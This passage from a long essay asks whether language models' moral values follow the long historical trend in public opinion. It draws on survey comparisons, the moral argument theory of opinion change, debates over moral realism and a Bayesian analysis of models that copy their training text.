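The disagreement may have other causes. Yakura and colleagues deliberately chose contested questions, and they had to force GPT-5.5 to take a side because it often didn't. The models also differ in size and training. Levine and colleagues built a "modern twin" of talkie, which has the same design but was trained on web text. Giving it the same twelve sentences would be a fairer test of how much the training text matters. Talkie's own training text also seems to contain some information about later events, since the model can recall facts about the United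 Nations.

Talkie is also not a model of educated reformers in particular. Yakura and colleagues compared its answers to eight of the questions with the oldest available Gallup results, and its answers matched the majority of the public on five, although those polls were taken after its training text ends. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, which is closer to the educated class because almost 98% of its text comes from books in Harvard Library's collections. But most of those books date from the nineteenth century, before the reform movements of the 1910s reached their peak.

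The twelve questions did not cover sterilisation or alcohol. Talkie would be a good model to ask about both, because its training text covers *Buck v. Bell* and most of Prohibition but ends before the Nazi sterilisation law and the repeal of the Eighteenth Amendment.

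## Telling the long trend from class and fashion

In Huemer's account, moral progress starts with people much like those who write a language model's training text. *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* assumes that some people notice their society's moral errors better than others. Even they rarely depart far from the views they grew up with, so they propose a modest change and a later generation proposes another. Huemer thinks these reformers tend to win partly because they are less biased than their opponents on average, so they come across better in debate. He also thinks they are more likely to be authors, professors, or business and political leaders. For example, a talented writer who wants more tolerance of homosexuality has more influence than a steelworker who wants attitudes to stay the same.

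Realists and critics should both expect a model's values to resemble those of educated people. A realist can say that the model learned from the reformers, and a critic can say that it learned from one social class. The educated Americans who backed sterilisation in the 1920s also fitted Huemer's description of reformers. To tell a trend from a class habit or a fashion, we need to know what happens to a view after educated people adopt it.

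### Whom the models resemble in Europe

The most detailed evidence on whom models resemble comes from the European Social Survey. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) compared the answers of ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek with those of 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel, who took the survey in 2023 and 2024. The questions covered subjects such as trust, climate change, gay rights, income differences and obedience in children. A person whose answers matched a model's exactly scored 1, and the score fell the more their answers differed from the model's.

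The scores rose with education, with a noticeable jump between master's degrees and doctorates. They also rose with income and fell with religiosity. Most of the gaps were small when converted into steps on a question with 11 options.

| Groups compared | Gap in average score | Equivalent steps |
|---|---|---|
| Swedes and Bulgarians | 0.090 | 1.0 |
| Protestants and the religious groups that fitted worst (Muslims and Eastern Orthodox) | 0.051 | 0.6 |
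| People most and least comfortable on their household income | 0.039 | 0.4 |
| Women and men | 0.010 | 0.1 |

These averages don't hold other factors constant, so part of the education gap may come from income or country. But Wightman and colleagues did separate country from the other factors by reweighting the respondents so that every country had roughly the same mix of education, income, religion and other traits. The gaps between countries hardly shrank. Country alone explained between 7% and 28% of the variation in people's scores, depending on the model, which was about as much as all 15 social factors combined, or more. If the models had simply picked up the outlook of an international educated class, a Swede and a Bulgarian with the same schooling, income and religion should match them about equally well.

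On average, the models fitted the youngest and oldest people worse than those in between, though the pattern differed from model to model. This is a problem for the realist, because if younger generations carry moral opinion forward, a model that is further along should fit the young best. Some other results are hard for the critic to explain. The models fitted people in the countryside better than people in big cities, and they had a better than average fit with both the people who spent the least time online and those who spent the most.

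Like Santurkar and colleagues' alignment score, this one has no direction, so it can show which people the models resemble but not whether those people are ahead of everyone else. It also favours models that choose the middle of the scale, because nobody's answer can be very far from the middle. Claude Opus 4.7 often chose the middle and had the highest average score, 0.745.

### Why some opinions spread

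The moral argument theory, developed by the Swedish researchers Kimmo Eriksson and Pontus Strimling, tries to explain why public opinion moves in one direction, and why it moves faster on some issues than others. *How does political discussion frequency impact political moral opinions?* sets out its four assumptions:

1. People often hear arguments about moral issues.
2. Arguments about harm, violence, fairness and liberty matter to nearly everyone, while arguments about authority, loyalty and purity matter mainly to conservatives.
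3. People agree about which kinds of argument support which opinion, even when they disagree about the opinion.
4. People are more likely to change their minds when they hear a kind of argument that matters to them.

*Different Populations Agree on Which Moral Arguments Underlie Which Opinions* examined the third and most surprising assumption by comparing groups such as liberals and conservatives, and people in the United States, Britain, Israel and Brazil. The groups mostly agreed on which arguments lie behind which opinions. For example, both supporters and opponents of gay marriage can see that supporters appeal to fairness and opponents appeal to tradition.

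On each issue, then, one side usually has an *argument advantage*, which means that it is easier to defend with the kinds of argument that nearly everyone accepts. To measure it, researchers show people a list of general arguments, such as that someone is denied their rights, and ask which ones could support each side. Then they calculate, for the widely accepted kinds only,

*argument advantage = average share choosing an argument for the opinion − average share choosing it for the opposite opinion*

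The result lies between −1 and 1. If, on average, 60% of people chose these arguments for an opinion and 20% chose them against it, the opinion's advantage would be 0.4.

It is easy to see why this would move liberals, who respond only to the widely accepted arguments. Conservatives respond to both kinds, so no side should have an edge with them. They move anyway, because they hear more and more arguments from the side that liberals are joining. Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Global directions of change in moral norms*, give a mathematical model of this process, which simplifies to

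*change among liberals = k × [a × p × (1 − l) − (1 − a) × (l − p)]*

*change among conservatives = k × (p − c)*

Here *l* and *c* are the shares of liberals and conservatives who hold the opinion with the advantage, *p* is the share of the whole population that holds it, *a* is the size of the advantage, and *k* reflects how often people hear arguments and how easily they change their minds.

Suppose that the population is half liberal and half conservative, half of each group holds the opinion, *a* is 0.4 and *k* is 0.1. After one round, support rises to 51% among liberals and stays at 50% among conservatives. In the next round conservatives gain 0.05 percentage points, but only because liberals have raised overall support to 50.5%.

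### How well the theory has done

Eriksson, Vartanova and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive ability and ideology join forces in the culture war*, tested the theory on American opinion from 1974 to 2018. Across 35 policies on subjects such as abortion and banning books, the correlation between a policy's argument advantage and its trend in public support was 0.79.

The same study bears on the problem of class. People who did better on a ten-word vocabulary test were more likely to support the policies with an argument advantage (a correlation of 0.85), even after controlling for education and income. The arguments could explain both why these opinions were spreading and why verbally skilled people tended to favour them. But the effect was much stronger among liberals, and on legal abortion it was almost absent among conservatives. If the theory is right, intelligence leads people to progressive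 opinions only when they also care mainly about harm, fairness and liberty. The popular hypothesis that models are progressive because they are intelligent leaves out this condition.

In the global study, which covered 33 issues and 94 societies, the correlation was lower, at 0.63. Opinion moved faster in societies where people rely more on widely accepted arguments. This would help explain why opinion on homosexuality can move in the same direction in countries such as Canada and Hong Kong while the gap between them widens.

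The theory has also been used to make forecasts. *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change* (Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson, 2022) gives predictions for 102 opinions up to 2030 and checks 60 of them against the 2021 General Social Survey. The predicted direction was right for 68%, compared with 60% for a simple continuation of past trends. Without 14 questions connected to the murder of George Floyd or the attack on the Capitol, the figures were 76% and 61%, though the researchers had not planned that comparison in advance.

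The forecasts were less accurate about how far opinion would move. Opinion on spanking shifted by about 12 points in three years and the forecast missed by about 10, though the survey's move to the web may account for some of the shift. Later results are mixed. Support for legal abortion for any reason, which has an argument advantage, rose from 52% in 2018 to about 60% in 2024. Acceptance of same-sex relations has the largest argument advantage of all 33 issues in the global study, yet it fell from 62% in 2021 to 55% in 2024. The theory allows for temporary interruptions, so the forecasts for 2030 will be a fairer test.

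These studies only observe opinions. In an experiment reported in *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, Jansson and Strimling (2025) gave 375 people arguments on nine issues. Arguments about care and fairness could sway people in general, while arguments about authority, loyalty and purity mostly swayed conservatives. In the Institute for Futures Studies' *Built-in moral tilt in the public debate*, Strimling describes this result as a tilt built into the debate. Strimling and colleagues acknowledge that earlier experiments gave mixed results.

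My main doubt about a theory like this would be the order of events.

Researchers measured the argument advantages recently, after most of the change in opinion had happened. People may find the winning side's arguments easier to recognise because they have heard them for decades, in which case the trend would partly explain the advantage. Nobody has directly tested whether these advantages stay the same over time. The forecasts help a little, because the researchers measured the advantages before the opinions they were predicting. The theory also doesn't explain why change sped up when it did, since people could already argue about harm and fairness in Aristotle's day. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that prosperity after industrialisation may have started the process.

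### Training models to be harmless and honest

In *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, Hagendorff (2025) argues that the left-wing skew follows from developers' goal of making models helpful, harmless and honest. In practice, harmlessness means avoiding hate speech, harassment and discrimination, which is a progressive priority. Honesty means following the best evidence, and Hagendorff thinks the right rejects expert opinion more often on subjects such as climate change and vaccines. He concludes that a harmless and honest model must lean left, and that researchers who call the lean a problem are in effect arguing against alignment.

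The argument about harmlessness depends on already knowing what counts as harm. Someone who believes that abortion kills a child will think a model harmful if it helps to arrange an abortion, and an animal advocate will say the same of a model that books a bullfight. Developers who want a harmless model still have to choose between such views.

Being more honest can also make a model less left-leaning. Most of the models that Lee and colleagues tested on economic results erred towards the interventionist side, so a more accurate model would have leaned less that way. Most models also decline to say whether abortion should be legal. Declining is neither dishonest nor obviously harmful, so a model can meet both aims without taking the left's side.

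"Inevitable" is therefore too strong, but a weaker version of the thesis is plausible. Hagendorff concedes that training concentrates on harm and fairness and leaves out or plays down authority, loyalty, purity and free speech. Kirgis found much the same emphasis in models' answers.

### A possible common cause

If both accounts are roughly right, arguments about harm and fairness drive both the historical trend and the models' skew. A model, with its very large vocabulary, would then be like an extreme case of the liberals in Eriksson and Strimling's theory. Its match with the trend on same-sex relations would not be just a coincidence, because the same kinds of argument would have shaped both the model's answers and public opinion.

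The two accounts differ on liberty. In the moral argument theory, liberty is among the arguments that nearly everyone accepts, while Hagendorff lists free speech among the values that training neglects. So models should match the trend where harm, fairness and liberty all support the same side, as with divorce, and do worse where preventing harm means restricting someone. Soft drugs would be a good test, because much of the case for accepting them rests on liberty. In the global study, acceptance of soft drugs rose faster than acceptance on any other issue except homosexuality. Hagendorff's description may already be going out of date, though, since Anthropic's 2026 constitution generally favours autonomy on personal risks.

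Researchers could check the link by asking models the 33 questions from the global study. If the models differ from the public most where harm and fairness arguments are most one-sided, and liberty arguments make little difference, that would support the link. But a model that had merely copied people moved by those arguments would show the same pattern. Comparing each model with its version from before post-training would help separate the two explanations.

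### Five tests for a trend

Huemer argues that the liberal shift has been too long, widespread and coherent to be a coincidence. His argument suggests three tests of whether a particular opinion belongs to that long trend. The problem of class suggests a fourth test, and the moral argument theory suggests a fifth.

- **Duration:** has opinion moved the same way for several decades, apart from short reversals?
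- **Classes:** has the view spread well beyond university graduates?
- **Countries:** has opinion moved the same way in most parts of the world?
- **Argument advantage:** is the view easier to defend with widely accepted kinds of argument?
- **Broad liberalism:** do moral equality, individual dignity and opposition to gratuitous coercion favour it?

The table applies them to the issues examined so far. The numbers are argument advantages from Strimling and colleagues, with the sign reversed where their question stated the opposite view. "For" and "against" are inferences from the direction of the 2022 forecasts.

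| View | Duration | Classes | Countries | Argument advantage | Broad liberalism | Models and the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slavery is wrong | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not measured | Yes | Level |
| Same-sex relations are acceptable | Yes | Yes | Partly | 0.57 | Yes | Models ahead |
| Divorce is acceptable | Yes | Yes | Partly | 0.44 | Yes | Models probably ahead |
| Women need not keep to traditional roles | Yes | Yes | Mostly | 0.45 | Yes | Models probably ahead |
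| Parents should not hit children | Yes | Unclear | Mixed | 0.28 | Yes | Models probably ahead |
| The death penalty is wrong | In law | Unclear | In law | For | Probably | Unclear |
| Abortion is acceptable | Disputed | Unclear | Partly | 0.20 | Undecided | Most models neutral |
| Immigrants should have equal rights | No | Unclear | No | 0.47 | Partly | No clear skew |
| Changing one's gender is acceptable | No | Unclear | Mixed | Not measured | Partly | Unknown |
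| The state should redistribute more | No | No trend | No | Not measured | Undecided | Models somewhat left |
| Medical testing on animals is wrong | 25 years | Yes | Unclear | Not measured | Unclear | Not measured |
| Racists should not be allowed to speak | Since 1990 | Partly | Unclear | Against | No | Mixed |

The tests agree most on same-sex relations, divorce and women's roles, where models also seem to be ahead of the public. Acceptance of same-sex relations is no longer specific to graduates. In 2022, 71% of the American public accepted them. About two-fifths of American adults have a degree, so even if every graduate accepted same-sex relations, about half of everyone else must have too.

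The tests disagree most on immigration. Equal rights for legal immigrants have one of the largest argument advantages in the global study, but support for them fell across the 25 countries with data. Strimling and colleagues suggest that rising migration made people worry about its social and economic effects, and a list of moral arguments doesn't capture those worries. A model that followed only the arguments would move away from the public on this issue while seeming to reason well.

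Hitting children is a less obvious miss. Laws and American opinion have moved against it, and the arguments are against it too, yet across 35 countries people became slightly more likely to say that parents can be justified in beating their children. The two trends may not be strictly comparable, because "beating" is a harsher word than "spanking", but the international evidence for a shift against hitting children is weaker than the spread of legal bans suggests.

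On abortion, these surveys give stronger evidence of a trend than Gallup's do. In the General Social Survey, support for legal abortion for any reason rose from 35% in 1978 to 52% in 2018. Acceptance also rose on average across 93 countries, at a rate that would take a country from 30% to about 35% in a decade. GPT-5.5's permissive answers may therefore be closer to a long trend than the flat Gallup averages suggest. But the argument advantage is modest, and a broadly liberal outlook doesn't settle whether a fetus counts as a person.

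Redistribution shows no long trend for models to follow, and the theory's developers leave open whether the theory applies to economic policy. Their forecasts were more accurate than a prediction of no change on a few questions about welfare, so the theory may apply in part.

The tests split differently on tolerance of racist speakers. The theory predicted that it would grow, but it fell sharply. The murder of George Floyd may explain some of the drop, but tolerance was still lower in 2024, and arguments about harm to minorities may be gaining support relative to arguments about liberty. If that continues for another generation, models that put preventing harm first will match the direction of opinion while moving away from broad liberalism.

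Passing all five tests is weaker evidence than passing five unrelated tests would be. The tests for broad liberalism and argument advantage overlap because both favor views that protect people from harm, unfairness and coercion. Researchers also developed the argument theory to explain trends they had already observed.

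## Whether a match would show that the values are correct

Models are probably ahead of the public on same-sex relations, divorce and women's roles, in the direction that opinion has moved for decades. To conclude that the models are right on these issues, we would need an argument like this one:

1. Moral opinion on the issue has moved in one direction for a long time.
2. The best explanation is that people have been getting closer to the moral truth.
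3. The truth lies further in the same direction.
4. The model's answer is further in that direction than the public's.
5. So the model's answer is closer to the truth than the public's.

The first and fourth premises are fairly well supported on these issues, at least in Western countries. The second is Huemer's realist reply, which is one of several competing replies. The third is easy to overlook. The conclusion can be false even if all four premises are true.

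### Overshooting

In *Does the Arc of History Bend Toward Justice?*, Schwitzgebel (2025) imagines scoring a culture's values from −1 to +1 on 26 scales. Suppose the correct value on one scale is +0.8, public opinion has risen to +0.7 because people are learning, and a model is at +1. All four premises are then true, but the model is off by 0.2 and the public by only 0.1. Similarly, a model opposed to all punishment wouldn't necessarily be closest to the truth just because punishment has become milder for centuries.

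Huemer (2018) argues in *Debunking leftward progress* that the recent growth of regulation and redistribution in liberal democracies doesn't show that these policies are objectively good. That seems right, but a realist who accepts some trends as progress and not others needs a way to tell them apart that doesn't depend on which policies he likes.

The second premise is also less obvious than it looks. Schwitzgebel points out that anyone who accepts present values will naturally find the present closer to the truth than the past. A Spartan looking at modern Europe would see decline. The impression of progress is therefore weak evidence, and the case for moral realism has to rest on the shape of the trend.

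### Nine trends or one

Huemer lists nine issues, including war, slavery, torture and women's suffrage, on which opinion became more liberal. If each change had been a separate coin toss between liberal and illiberal, the chance of nine liberal results would be 1 in 512.

Hopster objects that the changes were not separate. Campaigns for racial and sexual equality both appealed to rights and influenced each other, and the decline of empires helped democracy spread. If the nine issues amount to three separate changes, the chance rises to 1 in 8. Countries also influenced one another. The American Revolution set an example for the French one, and governments negotiated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights through the United Nations. A character in the Slate Star Codex dialogue notes that important people in France, Russia, China and Nigeria all wear neckties, which doesn't make ties the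 objectively correct fashion.

A realist can answer that correct ideas also spread by imitation. Very few of the doctors who accept the germ theory of disease, for example, discovered it for themselves. This is a good answer, but it means that the number of countries that adopted liberal values is not much evidence that those values are correct. The case for these values depends on how the first people to hold them came to do so.

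Hopster attributes the direction of the trend to societies facing similar problems and learning similar lessons. Industrial economies replaced agricultural ones, trade brought strangers into regular contact, and Nazi rule gave Europe a traumatic experience of violent racism. People also try to be consistent. Someone who condemns dog fighting but eats factory-farmed meat may feel pressed to explain the difference or change one of the two views.

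Hopster's best example is slavery. People had argued against it long before the nineteenth century, but he cites historical research arguing that abolitionists succeeded only once wage labour offered a competitive alternative. If they had succeeded simply because they recognised a moral truth, it is hard to see why the earlier arguments failed.

This is compatible with Huemer's theory, in which bias hides moral truths, since people who profit from slavery are biased. The critic in the Slate Star Codex dialogue makes a similar point about temptation when she expects everyone to discover a respect for animals as soon as someone invents a good vat-grown burger. A realist would say that cheap substitutes let people see what was always true, while a sceptic would say that values follow convenience. Both expect the same change in opinion, so the change isn't evidence for one view over the other.

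### Self-interest and safer societies

Cofnas denies that anti-realists should expect societies to diverge. Most people in any society dislike being beaten, robbed or ordered around, so when majorities gain power they tend to demand better treatment. One group's success then encourages the next to make its own demands. In 1780 an enslaved woman in Massachusetts, later known as Elizabeth Freeman, heard a public reading of the state's new constitution, which said that all men are born free and equal. She sued for her freedom and won.

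Cofnas asks why the white colonists did not apply equality to slaves if they had recognised a truth about it. The same question arises about the French revolutionaries, who proclaimed the rights of man and then banned women's political clubs. Huemer would answer that reformers see only a little further than their neighbours. That is possible, but these reformers tended to extend equality only as far as it suited their own interests.

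Self-interest doesn't explain why people who were never at risk of slavery opposed it, so Cofnas adds two other causes. Richer states police their territory better, and people who seldom see violence become more sensitive to it. They also have less reason to fear others, which makes it easier to empathize with them. He noted in 2019 that the American murder rate had fallen by about half since the 1990s, though nobody thinks Americans came to disapprove of murder more strongly.

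A realist could say that empathy is how people detect moral truths. Cofnas replies that evolutionary biologists can explain empathy by its benefits to relatives and to partners who return favours, without appealing to moral truth. An evolved capacity can still be reliable, as eyesight is, but eyesight helped our ancestors survive by detecting real dangers such as cliffs. Nobody has shown that empathy had to detect real wrongs to be useful. Cofnas concludes only that convergence by itself supports neither side, which is hard to dispute.

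### A realism built on self-interest

Arvan (2021), in *From Rational Self-Interest to Liberalism*, accepts Cofnas's history but argues that it supports a different kind of realism. On this view, moral truths are truths about what people have reason to do, given their own ends. Oppressed people are better off free in the long run. Their oppressors also have reason to grant them rights, because oppressed people tend to revolt. Following self-interest would then be a way of finding moral truths.

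Philosophers disagree about whether this theory counts as moral realism. What serves a person's ends doesn't depend on anyone's moral opinions, but it does depend on what people want, and many realists think morality should bind people whatever they want. Arvan admits that some tyrants and slaveholders may benefit from oppression throughout their lives. The theory can explain why their societies changed over generations, but it less easily explains why those individuals acted wrongly.

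It would also support some model values better than others. Unlike women and slaves, pigs can't organise and demand rights, so on this theory their treatment matters mainly to the extent that people sympathise with them. A model that cared more about pigs than most people do would therefore get little support from it.

### National wealth and predictable drift

In a post on Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson offers a simpler rival explanation, that wealth makes countries more liberal. Rich countries have more liberal values than poor ones, countries become more liberal as they grow richer, and an unusual jump in wealth brings an unusual shift in values. He thinks this explains most of the changes on Huemer's list, and asks why it shouldn't explain all of them.

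One reason is that countries with similar wealth can change by different amounts, as Canada and Hong Kong did on homosexuality. Wealth could also help people find the truth. Rich countries have more accurate beliefs about disease, and nobody thinks this discredits medicine. But Hanson adds that within a country, the people who hold these values more strongly are not richer on average. If comfort and leisure helped people see moral truths, we might expect the rich to hold these values more strongly than their neighbours do.

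His other objection is about how learning works. For a perfectly rational learner,

*belief now = average of the beliefs that new evidence might produce, weighted by their probabilities*

Suppose a juror thinks it 60% likely that a defendant is guilty, and one witness is still to testify. If there is an even chance that the testimony will raise her estimate to 80%, there must be an even chance that it will lower her estimate to 40%. If she knew that her estimate would rise whatever the witness said, she should raise it immediately. Rational beliefs should therefore change in unpredictable directions, but moral opinion has moved steadily in one direction.

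This is a serious problem for the idea that societies are perfectly rational learners. Huemer instead holds that each generation corrects only part of the error it inherits. Medical opinion on hand-washing also moved in one direction for decades, because many doctors resisted good evidence.

If moral views drifted predictably and reliably towards the truth, a rational person would adopt the expected final view now. Defenders of the models' values think the models have done roughly this. But doing so requires knowing where the drift will end, and nobody yet has a good method for working that out.

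### The contingentist challenge

The rivals so far offer explanations of moral progress. Leffler (2023), in *Contingency, Sociality, and Moral Progress*, accepts that progress has happened and argues that realists of Huemer's kind can't explain how we know about it. His target is non-naturalism, the view that moral facts are independent of minds, cause nothing, and are known through rational intuition. In outline:

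1. Influences such as upbringing, group loyalty and bias have done much to shape people's moral attitudes, and none of them reliably leads to such facts.
2. Either these influences are related to the moral facts in some way, or they are not.
3. If they are not, people's attitudes have almost certainly missed the facts.
4. If they are, someone has to explain how, and a good explanation of moral progress is unlikely to include facts that cause nothing.
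5. Either way, people don't know these moral facts.

A standard realist reply to the evolutionary version of this argument is that survival is good and evolution gave people beliefs that help them survive, so those beliefs will often be true. Leffler answers that this reply can't be extended to culture, because humans share one evolutionary history but almost any moral view can become fashionable somewhere.

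The first premise is open to question. Leffler counts social learning as unreliable because falsehoods spread as easily as truths, but scientific beliefs also spread through social learning. He replies that people can check factual beliefs. For example, someone taught that a howling noise at midnight is a ghost can go outside and find that it is the wind. Huemer's comparison with mathematics doesn't fully answer this, because mathematicians have proofs, and it is unclear what the equivalent would be in a dispute about abortion.

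A realist could also hold that moral facts exist but nobody knows them. That position is consistent, but it is useless for defending a model's values. The challenge doesn't refute some other views. For instance, if moral properties are natural ones, the badness of slavery could have helped cause its abolition. Sauer's *Moral Teleology* also defends moral progress, while arguing that realism can't account for it.

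### A witness who copies

Even if a realist can answer all of this, and the trend is some evidence of moral truth, a model's agreement would add no further evidence if the model learned its answer from text that the trend produced. Counting that agreement as confirmation would be like buying several copies of the same morning newspaper to make sure that its reports are true, to use Wittgenstein's example.

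Bayes' rule makes the point precisely:

*odds after = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false)*

Suppose someone gives a 50% probability to the claim that hitting children is wrong. She then learns that opinion has been turning against hitting children. She thinks this shift had an 80% chance of happening if the claim is true and a 40% chance if it is false, because wealth or imitation might have caused it anyway. Her odds for the claim rise from 1:1 to 2:1, which is a probability of about 67%.

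She then asks a chatbot, which agrees that hitting children is wrong. How much this should change her view depends on where the answer came from. The middle columns show the percentage chance that the chatbot would agree, given that she already knows the trend.

| The chatbot | If the claim is true | If the claim is false | Her final probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats its training text | 100% | 100% | 67% |
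| Copies 90% of the time and otherwise judges independently | 98% | 94% | 68% |
| Judges independently, as reliably as the trend | 80% | 40% | 80% |

A copying chatbot would have agreed anyway, so its answer gives her no new evidence. Asking more chatbots doesn't help. Agreement from ten independent judges would raise the probability above 99.9%, but agreement from ten copies would leave it at 67%. The leading models share much of their training text, so their agreement with one another is closer to agreement among copies.

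The result in this example also depends on how convincing the rival explanations are. Someone fully convinced by Cofnas or Hanson would think the trend equally likely whether or not the claim was true. Her confidence in the claim would therefore stay at 50% after she learned of the trend, and also after she learned that a chatbot had copied it.

A copied answer can still be useful. If she had known nothing about the history of opinion on hitting children, she could have learned it from the chatbot. But she would be wrong to count the trend and the chatbot's answer as two pieces of evidence.

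Post-training doesn't provide independent evidence either, because the people who rate a model's answers and the staff who write its guidelines grew up with the same trend. They may have judged some issues for themselves, but then the evidence is their judgment, which the model reproduces.

### What independence would require

A model's answer would count as separate evidence if the model were more likely to give it when it was true than when it was false, even after accounting for everything in its training. Values the model reached through reasoning that was not in its training text might meet this condition.

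Researchers could look for such values by removing an issue from the training text. They might delete every discussion of whether farm animals matter morally, train a model on the rest, and ask it how people should treat pigs. If the model condemned factory farming, it could not have copied that conclusion, though it could have copied the premises, since the remaining text would be full of modern ideas about suffering and fairness. Consistency alone wouldn't require the model to condemn factory farming, because if it noticed a conflict between condemning dog fighting and accepting factory farms, it could resolve the conflict by approving of both.

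A more demanding test would be to train separate models on traditions that had little contact, such as early Chinese and early Latin writing, and let each reason at length about slavery. If they all moved away from the views in their texts and towards the same conclusion, imitation would be a poor explanation. Cofnas could instead attribute the agreement to the fact that writers in every tradition disliked being abused. Even so, the result would be better evidence that the values are correct than the agreement among today's chatbots.

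Researchers could also train a model to hold a view and see whether it abandons that view after reasoning about it. Existing results give little reason to expect that it would. Fine-tuning made copies of one model side with either American party, and talkie, the model trained on text from before 1931, mostly gave the moral answers of that time. But neither experiment gave the models much chance to reason their way to a different view.

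If a model did produce a new moral argument, people could evaluate the argument without assuming that the model was reliable, just as they can check a proof without trusting its author. They would still have to decide whether to accept the premises.

### When a model goes against the trend

A realist who counts a match in a model's favour has to count a mismatch against it. In the example, the trend had an 80% chance of favouring the claim if it was true and a 40% chance if it was false. The chances of opinion moving the other way were therefore 20% and 60%, and if it had done so, the probability of the claim would have fallen from 50% to 25%. That would be a reason to doubt the claim, but far from a refutation.

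Trends can also be wrong for a generation or more, as when sterilisation laws spread in the United States. On Huemer's own account, moral progress begins with people who disagree with nearly everyone around them, so the first people to reject slavery would have failed any test of agreement with the trend.

A stalled trend is even weaker evidence of which values are correct. Schwitzgebel suggests that if history does move towards moral truth, correct values should be "magnetic", so that societies close to them stay close and societies far away drift towards them. Opinion that hardly changes could then be close to the truth, or it could be stuck because two sides are evenly matched. American opinion on abortion would look much the same in either case. To tell the two cases apart, we would need records of moral opinion from many cultures over several centuries, but surveys cover less than one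 century.

If a model's view goes against both the historical trend and the training text, the model probably didn't copy it. The view is more likely to be an accident of training than a discovery, as with the models that gave pensions a far smaller share of the budget than any European government would. But people could ask the model for its reasons and judge those.
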